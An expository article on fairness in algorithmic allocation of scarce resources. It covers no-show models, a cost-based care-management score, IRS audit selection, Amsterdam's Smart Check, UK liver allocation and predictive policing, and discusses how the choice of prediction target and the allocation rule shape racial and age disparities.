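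Murray estimates in *Using the EHR and data science to change how we deliver healthcare* that UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, loses 267,000 appointment slots a year to missed visits. Epic, the records company whose no-show scores Agovi and colleagues tested in Texas, supplied the hospital system with a model that predicts no-shows from 22 variables. Clinics could have used its scores to choose which patients to double-book.

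Murray and two colleagues, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina, wrote about Epic's model for predicting missed visits in Health Affairs (2020) as a case of discrimination by artificial intelligence. Before putting the model into use, they found that its variables included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*. They rebuilt it without such personal details, which did not make it less accurate. Epic's version ranked a patient who missed a visit above one who came 72.2% of the time, and the rebuilt version did so 72.8% of the time.

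The team still did not want to use the rebuilt model for overbooking because it counted past missed visits, and counting them had left a racial gap in the simulated remedies.

The hospital changed the allocation rule instead. Murray divides the possible responses to a high score into "patient positive" ones, such as reminders, outreach and Lyft rides, and "patient negative" ones, such as overbooking. The hospital used only the first kind. In a three-month pilot, 12 departments avoided 299 missed visits, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that no-show rates fell by an average of 9% from the year before. This is a relative change, so a no-show rate of 10% would fall to about 9.1%.

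Neither Murray nor Becker's Hospital Review gives true or false positive rates by race or income, so the case does not test equalised odds. The hospital never used the model to overbook patients, so the harm the team feared did not happen there. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* mentions the feedback loop between double-booking and missed visits, but only as an alleged risk. Rides could start a loop in the other direction, since each visit a patient attends should lower her next score.

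### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients most in need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored above the 55th.

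The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race, and it was roughly calibrated for cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

The score was not calibrated for illness, since at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the difference to spending. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because poverty, distance, discrimination and distrust of doctors kept Black patients from getting as much care. A model that predicts cost well will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

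To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
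| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the Black share of the patients selected. A hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money would lose some potential savings by switching, because the patients at the top of the list would account for less of its spending.

The study also gives a larger, better-known estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This exchange relied on the conditions patients actually had, which a hospital has to predict, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new model could achieve.

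Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn names at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

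The study by Obermeyer and colleagues shows that a model can pass a fairness test on the outcome it predicts and still direct help away from a group that needs it. The cause was the choice of target, and changing only the fairness test would have left most of the problem in place. The researchers concentrated on calibration and did not compare true and false positive rates, so the study provides no evidence about equalised odds. They also assumed, as the hospital did, that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme, and they did not measure how much worse patients fared because they missed out.

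### Who gets a tax audit

A tax audit can be a heavy burden for a poor household because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often withholds the refund until the audit ends. The scarce resource is examiners' time, and the IRS audits about one return in 190.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then measured the gap in audit rates using two methods. The first counts each return as partly Black and partly non-Black, in proportion to that probability, and the second fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability. Voter records from North Carolina, which include race, indicated that the first method understates the gap and the second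 overstates it. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, with the IRS auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Black claimants were more likely to be audited at every level of underreported tax, including zero. The selection therefore failed equalised odds, if the task was to find people who owed tax. Staff prejudice is an unlikely explanation, because software chose most of these returns without using race.

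Elzayn and colleagues avoided the problem of selective labels by using 71,878 returns that the IRS had chosen at random for research. They used the claimants' returns to simulate audits with two targets, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. One target was the amount of tax credit overclaimed, and the other was all underreported tax.

| Target | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
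|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All underreported tax, known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The first row is close to what the IRS did, and public documents confirm that its main programme for these claimants targets overclaimed credits. The gap reverses when the model is used to find all underreported tax.

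The rows marked "known in advance" describe a model that never makes a mistake. Its error rates are equal, at zero in both groups, yet if its target is overclaimed credits, it audits Black claimants almost twice as often as others. This result was calculated from real tax returns rather than observed directly. Prediction errors widen the gap further, so both the target and the model seem to contribute to it. The IRS keeps the details of its model confidential, which limits how well outsiders can separate their effects.

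The targets select different people because they detect different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. By the lower estimate, this happened on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. One likely reason is that Black parents are less likely to be married, and people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. The largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black.

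Changing the target would make audits more expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of those audited, raising the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345. With the same budget, the IRS could audit only about a tenth as many claimants. Based on the averages in the table, it would find around $30 in underreported tax for each dollar it spent, instead of well over $100. An agency short of money therefore has a reason to keep the target that produces the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues object that it may be unfair to avoid auditing the people most likely to fight the result.

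The IRS also has reason to check claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). Improper payments rose from 24% of all EITC payments in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, although many came from honest mistakes about complicated rules.

What a model predicts can also shift audits between income groups. Elzayn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Black and co-authors, who compared models that predict whether a tax return contains an error with models that predict the error's size. Suppose a low earner has an 80% chance of owing $500 and a high earner has a 20% chance of owing $50,000. The first kind of model would select the low earner for audit, while the second would select the high earner, whose expected amount owed is $10,000, compared with $400 for the low earner.

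### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam tried to remove bias from their model before it affected anyone. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes the model, Smart Check, as a tool to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. As with tax audits, the scarce resource was investigators' time, and being investigated was a burden.

The city followed published advice on responsible AI and spent heavily on the project, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carries a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. When early tests showed bias, the developers reweighted the model's training data.

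Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose investigators found problems in 30 of 100 past applications from one group and 20 of 100 from another. The developers could count each problem case in the first group as 0.83 of a case and each one in the second as 1.25, then adjust the other cases so that each group still adds up to 100. Both groups would then have a problem rate of 25%, and the model would be less likely to associate membership of the first group with problems. However, reweighting balances only past records and only between the groups the developers chose.

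The city then ran a pilot on live applications, and some biases remained, including one against women. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, officials concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective enough, and the city scrapped it. The register lists September 2023 as the end date. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's blog post and a much weaker source than the investigation, adds that the model was first biased against migrants and men, and later against Dutch nationals and women. If that is right, the correction may have gone too far, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones.

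Smart Check shows that a correction made on old records may not hold for new applicants. It does not show that a fair model produced unfair investigations, because the model itself treated groups unequally in the pilot. The pilot served its purpose, since the city found the problem and stopped. Amsterdam also gave the journalists several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants, which few public agencies do.

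### Ranking patients for a donor liver

Britain's liver scheme ranks patients afresh each time a liver becomes available. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the health service began matching livers from deceased donors to adults on a national waiting list in 2018. An algorithm uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient to predict how long each patient would survive with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score.

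The British Liver Trust distinguishes ranking patients by benefit from two other approaches. The health service could instead give livers to those most likely to die without one, or to those likely to live longest after the operation. Ranking by benefit combines the two.

The main complaint about age is that the algorithm counts survival only over five years. The health service chose this period because it had little data on longer ones when it set up the scheme. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) argues that this underestimates the benefit for younger people.

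| Patient's age | Years of life with a transplant | Years without | Extra years in total | Extra years within the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 4 | 26 | 1 |
| 62 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years, but the older one gets the liver. Better predictions would not change this, because the algorithm would rank the two patients the same way even if it knew their futures exactly. The cause is what the algorithm was set to predict, as it was with the care programme and the tax audits.

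Younger patients already waited longer than older ones before 2018, and the gap then widened, according to agediscrimination.info. A defender of the scheme can point out that the 62-year-old in the example will die within a year without a liver, while the 30-year-old can wait for another. Deaths on the waiting list did fall after the change, and death rates became more equal across ages, so the scheme helped older patients by that measure of outcome fairness. But the health service also said it expected the scheme to increase life-years gained, which a score that counts only the first five years measures poorly.

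Liver cancer, as well as age, was a source of trouble. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* reports that patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic.

NHS Blood and Transplant has defended its way of designing such schemes in *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, which describes simulating many versions and showing the results to a working group that includes clinicians, statisticians and patients. On 4 October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the liver score. The update did not settle the dispute about age, and in 2025 patient groups responding to a public review of the scheme were still asking for more weight on years beyond the fifth.

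### When staff decide who goes next

Replacing an algorithm with human judgement does not guarantee equal waits. Most American emergency departments take patients in order of urgency and arrival, but staff can depart from that order. In *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care*, Sangal, Su and colleagues (2023) looked for cases in which a patient who arrived later went first without being more urgent. Treatment spaces were scarce, and each patient had a triage level instead of a score from a predictive model.

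In 314,763 visits, 28.8% of patients lost their place to someone whose case was no more urgent. Physician's Weekly reports that 24.8% of patients lost their place to someone equally urgent and 14.2% to someone less urgent, with some patients experiencing both. Staff were more likely to pass over patients who were Black, Hispanic or Spanish-speaking, or who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

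Patients who lost their place to someone with an equally urgent case were also more likely to get a bed in a hallway or to leave without treatment, according to Healthcare Dive. JBHE's *Study Finds Blacks Are More Likely Than Whites to Be Jumped* reports no racial disparity among the most severe cases, such as strokes and major injuries. Staff may have less room for discretion when a patient's life is in danger.

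The departments failed the fairness check, which was whether they treated patients with the same triage level equally. The gap arose in how staff applied the allocation rule. Some departures from the rule may have had good reasons that the records leave out, such as a patient having stepped outside when a bed came free. The figures could also understate the problem, because they assume the triage levels were correct. If nurses underestimated how urgent Black patients' conditions were, a White patient with a more urgent triage level could go first without being counted as a queue jump.

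Sangal and colleagues recommend standardising triage, for example with software that makes clinicians explain why a patient has skipped ahead. Their study provides a baseline for human decisions but does not show that an algorithm would have treated the same patients more equally.

### What observation leaves open without a comparison group

The San Francisco hospital compared its no-show rates with those of the previous year. Suppose missed visits fell from 10% to 9.1% in the pilot departments, but also from 10% to 9.5% in similar departments that did not use the model, perhaps because the winter was mild. The reminders and rides would then account for less than half of the improvement. If the hospital had chosen departments that had just had an unusually bad year, some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The hospital would need a separate comparison for each racial group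 to find out whether one gained more than another.

The liver scheme's results have a similar weakness. The pandemic disrupted transplants less than three years after the scheme began, and from March to July 2020 the health service changed how it offered some livers. Comparing deaths before and after 2018 therefore mixes the effect of the score with those of other events. The waiting times alone also cannot show how many young people the score has harmed, since some of them would not have received a liver under the old rules either.

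A cut-off sometimes creates a comparison group. Patients just above the 97th percentile in the care programme were much like those just below it, but only those above it qualified automatically. If the two groups' health later diverged, the programme would be the likely reason. The comparison would show how much the programme helped patients near the cut-off, but not how much it would have helped the sicker Black patients whom the algorithm had ranked far below it.

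The comparison of targets was more reliable in the tax study because the IRS had picked some returns at random. The San Francisco hospital could have done something similar by randomly choosing which departments got the reminders first.

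## Randomised trials

Suppose the San Francisco hospital had drawn lots to decide which high-risk patients were offered a reminder or a ride. A mild winter would then have affected both groups alike, and so would unrecorded differences between patients, such as whether they had a reliable car. If the groups' no-show rates had differed by more than chance could explain, the offer would have been the cause.

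A randomised trial of a prediction tool measures the effect of using its predictions in one particular way. It does not show whether the predictions treat groups equally, or whether the hospital could have used them better.

McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, give an example of how results can mislead without a control group. At the University Hospital of Zurich, a scheduling coordinator telephoned 274 patients whom a model had flagged as likely to miss an MRI scan. Their no-show rate was 21.9%, almost the same as the 22.0% among 460 flagged patients whom nobody called. Among the patients called, 18.4% of the 158 who answered missed the scan, compared with 26.7% of the 116 who did not answer. Comparing only these two groups would suggest that the calls prevented almost a third of missed scans, but people who answer the phone are probably also more likely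 to keep appointments.

Assignment was only partly random, because all flagged patients went into the control group on days when the coordinator made no calls. The trial was also so small that it could have missed a real reduction of up to about six percentage points.

### Calls from staff in Cleveland

*Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that serves many disadvantaged patients. The trial covered adult internal medicine patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of these patients, in addition to the usual automated reminders. The schedulers offered transport or a remote appointment to patients who mentioned an obstacle, according to *Case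 Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (Case Western Reserve University, 2023).

Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, gives the results for 2,858 patients in the called group and 2,982 in the control group.

| | No-show rate, called | No-show rate, not called | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 33% | 36% | 3 points |
| Black patients | 36% | 42% | 6 points |

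Both reductions were statistically significant. Flagel reports no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation from the rounded overall rates gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points for the overall reduction.

The university's article reports a much larger effect, a 36% reduction in no-show rates among Black patients. That figure seems to be the called group's no-show rate, mistaken for the size of the reduction. A fall from 42% to 36% is a relative reduction of about 14%.

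The calls narrowed the racial gap because Black patients benefited more than average. If half the patients had been Black, for example, the no-show rate among the others would have been 30% with or without a call, and the gap would have fallen from 12 points to six. Tarabichi suggests in the university's article that minority patients had less access to online reminders and were more likely to answer the phone.

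Before the trial, the team checked the model's calibration separately for Black and White patients. Flagel does not report true or false positive rates by race. If the model was calibrated in both groups, and Black patients missed more appointments overall, as they did among those flagged, then the model could not also have met equalised odds. The trial is therefore evidence that an institution can narrow a gap in outcomes without equal error rates if it uses the predictions to offer help.

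The trial cannot show how much the model contributed, because everyone in it had a high predicted risk. MetroHealth might have done as well by calling patients at random, or by calling everyone if it had had the staff. In their Texas study, Agovi and colleagues weighed the missed visits a clinic could target against the unnecessary outreach. Epic's model did better than contacting everyone or nobody only at some thresholds between 20% and 30%, above the 15% that MetroHealth used. However, MetroHealth had trained its version on local patients, and that version was much better at distinguishing patients who would miss a visit from those who would attend.

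### Other ways of offering help

Shah and co-authors published an earlier trial of targeted calls in 2016. It included 2,247 primary care patients at an American hospital, again with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%. A trained coordinator was due to call patients in one group a week before their appointment. The no-show rate was 22.8% in that group and 29.2% in the control group.

That rate left out appointments that patients had cancelled or moved. Of all booked appointments, patients attended 54.3% in the called group and 51.9% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The calls may therefore have helped the clinic more than they helped patients see a doctor, since a cancelled slot can go to someone else.

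*Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, reviewed this trial and seven other controlled studies published before the MetroHealth results. None of the three telephone reminder trials in the review reported results by race, income or any other group.

Text messages reduced no-shows by about 9% in a trial with 158,669 appointments, with no evidence that the effect varied by age, sex, race or the fee a patient paid. In a trial at a cancer clinic, calls from a patient navigator, who helps people deal with obstacles to treatment, reduced the no-show rate by 45%. The effect was statistically significant for White and African American patients but not for Hispanic or Asian patients, and for English speakers but not for speakers of other languages. The calls may still have helped the other groups, because a real benefit can fall short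 of significance when a group is small.

*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a cheaper kind of call at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Over four weeks in 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 59,994 patients with a high predicted risk of missing an appointment to receive text reminders either alone or with an automated call. Patients could use the call to confirm, cancel or move the appointment.

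The no-show rate was 9.6% with the call and 11.3% without it. Patients completed 77.8% of appointments with the call and 75.9% without it. Completed appointments rose most among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap, but the trial's overview includes no figures by race and no fairness criterion for the model.

### Trials of overbooking

A clinic could use the same kind of prediction to give flagged patients a worse, double-booked slot instead of a call. In MetroHealth's control group, 36% of flagged patients missed their appointment, so double-booking all of them would mostly have affected people who came.

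The trials of overbooking did not measure racial gaps, so the best evidence that overbooking causes one is still the replay in which Black patients waited about 30% longer. Oikonomidi and colleagues found two randomised trials and one non-randomised study, covering 31,766 appointments in all. The studies used different outcomes and had serious weaknesses, so the reviewers judged the effect of model-based overbooking on attendance uncertain.

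One of the randomised trials, at an American endoscopy clinic, shows that overbooked places can benefit patients as well as burden them. The researchers used the clinic's model to find appointments with a no-show risk above 45%. They then offered other patients a "fast track" place in the same half-day session, within two weeks instead of after more than 30 days. Patients who accepted had no fixed time and risked a long wait in the clinic or a new date if too many people came. The odds of taking such a place were about twice as high for African American patients as for White patients.

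That result could mean that African American patients gained earlier care, took on more of the risk of a crowded session, or both, but the review gives no waiting times by race. The clinic's rule also differed from the one in the replay, since patients chose the fast track and got an earlier appointment in return.

The non-randomised study, at an Italian MRI clinic, did measure waiting times. When the clinic overbooked the appointments with the highest predicted risk, patients waited 6.2 minutes longer on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. A small group could still have waited much longer than the average suggests.

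None of these trials compared overbooking with offers of help. The difference between the 30% gap and MetroHealth's six-point reduction does not measure the effect of changing the allocation rule, because the studies had different patients and models, and one measured waits while the other measured attendance.

### Police patrols in Los Angeles

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used a randomised trial to study a burden directly. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided each day whether they got an algorithm's map or a human analyst's, and they did not know which it was. The trial had 124 usable days in Foothill, 152 in North Hollywood and 234 in Southwest.

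The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using only the times and places of reported crimes. The researchers compared the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. They did not test the algorithm for equalised odds or calibration by race.

The number of arrests inside the boxes did change. The totals below combine the three divisions and adjust for North Hollywood having fewer days with the algorithm.

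| People arrested inside the boxes | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, and about two-thirds of the additional arrests were of Black people. Most of them took place in Southwest, where arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 to 158. A test that compares each group's share of arrests can miss such a change, because arrests can double in every group without changing any group's share. Across the three divisions, however, officers arrested slightly fewer Black people on the days assigned to the algorithm, so arrests seem to have become more concentrated in the boxes without becoming more common overall.

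Brantingham and colleagues point out that the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Based on their figures, officers made about nine arrests per 100 reported crimes in the algorithm's boxes and ten in the analyst's. This makes it less likely that the algorithm led officers to arrest people on weaker grounds. Residents of the boxes could still object to the extra patrols, and the trial did not measure stops or searches that ended without an arrest.

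Two of the researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, also had a financial interest in the question. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that the two men co-founded and direct PredPol, which sells predictive policing services.

### Why the patrol trial does not settle feedback

In the urn model, patrols add to the records used to decide where the next patrol goes. The Los Angeles trial neither confirms nor refutes this runaway feedback, partly because its control group was also subject to it, since an analyst who studies past crime may keep sending officers to the same places. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were already biased under both methods.

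Alternating between the algorithm's and the analyst's maps from day to day made long-term effects even harder to see. If patrols on Monday led to more crime reports in one area, those reports entered the records for Tuesday, whichever map officers used. Any build-up of reports would therefore have affected both the algorithm's days and the analyst's. To detect it, researchers would have to use the algorithm's maps in some areas and the analyst's in others for a long time, with separate records for each.

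The trial lasted 167 to 239 days, depending on the division, which may have been too short. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that, in simulations of Baltimore, predictive policing was fairer than sending patrols to established crime hotspots, but amplified bias faster in most scenarios. If the same happened in a real city, a short trial could end while the algorithm still looked better.

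The Los Angeles algorithm relied mainly on crimes the public had reported, and such reports weaken the feedback loop in the urn model. Brantingham and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for a system that uses arrests or focuses on crimes where officers have more discretion.

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a field trial in Pittsburgh that took a similar precaution by basing its forecasts on selected crime reports and emergency calls, without arrests or drug offences. The researchers assessed patrols to places with persistent violence and to places with a temporary rise, and considered both potentially useful in small programmes that pay attention to equity. Comparing two targets for patrols is closer to a test of allocation rules than comparing an algorithm with an analyst, but it does not keep the predictions the same while changing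 how the police use them.

### The missing trial

None of these trials keeps one model fixed, varies the allocation rule and measures each group's burden over time. The Zurich and Pennsylvania trials, both published in 2026, compared receiving a call with receiving none. A study in India that Flagel describes came closer in one respect, because it tested a rule for allocating a limited number of calls. A maternal health programme used a restless bandit, the method used for the charging station, to decide which women should get a call from a health worker. In a three-arm field study of 23,003 women, the rule reduced drops in engagement with the programme's voice messages by about 30% compared with the control group. Flagel reports no results by demographic group, and the study measured engagement rather than burden.

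To test scheduling, researchers could take a no-show model that meets equalised odds and randomly assign clinics to different uses of its flags. Some clinics would offer flagged patients calls and transport, some would double-book them, and others would ignore the flags. They would have to assign clinics instead of individual patients, because one patient's double-booking can delay everyone else in the session. The researchers would record waits, missed visits and changes in predicted risk for each group over at least a year, so that patients could return several times under the same rule.

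Some hospitals might refuse to double-book patients for a trial, and the San Francisco team probably would refuse too. Researchers could instead recruit clinics that already overbook and randomly choose which ones switch to calls, so that the trial doesn't introduce overbooking anywhere new.
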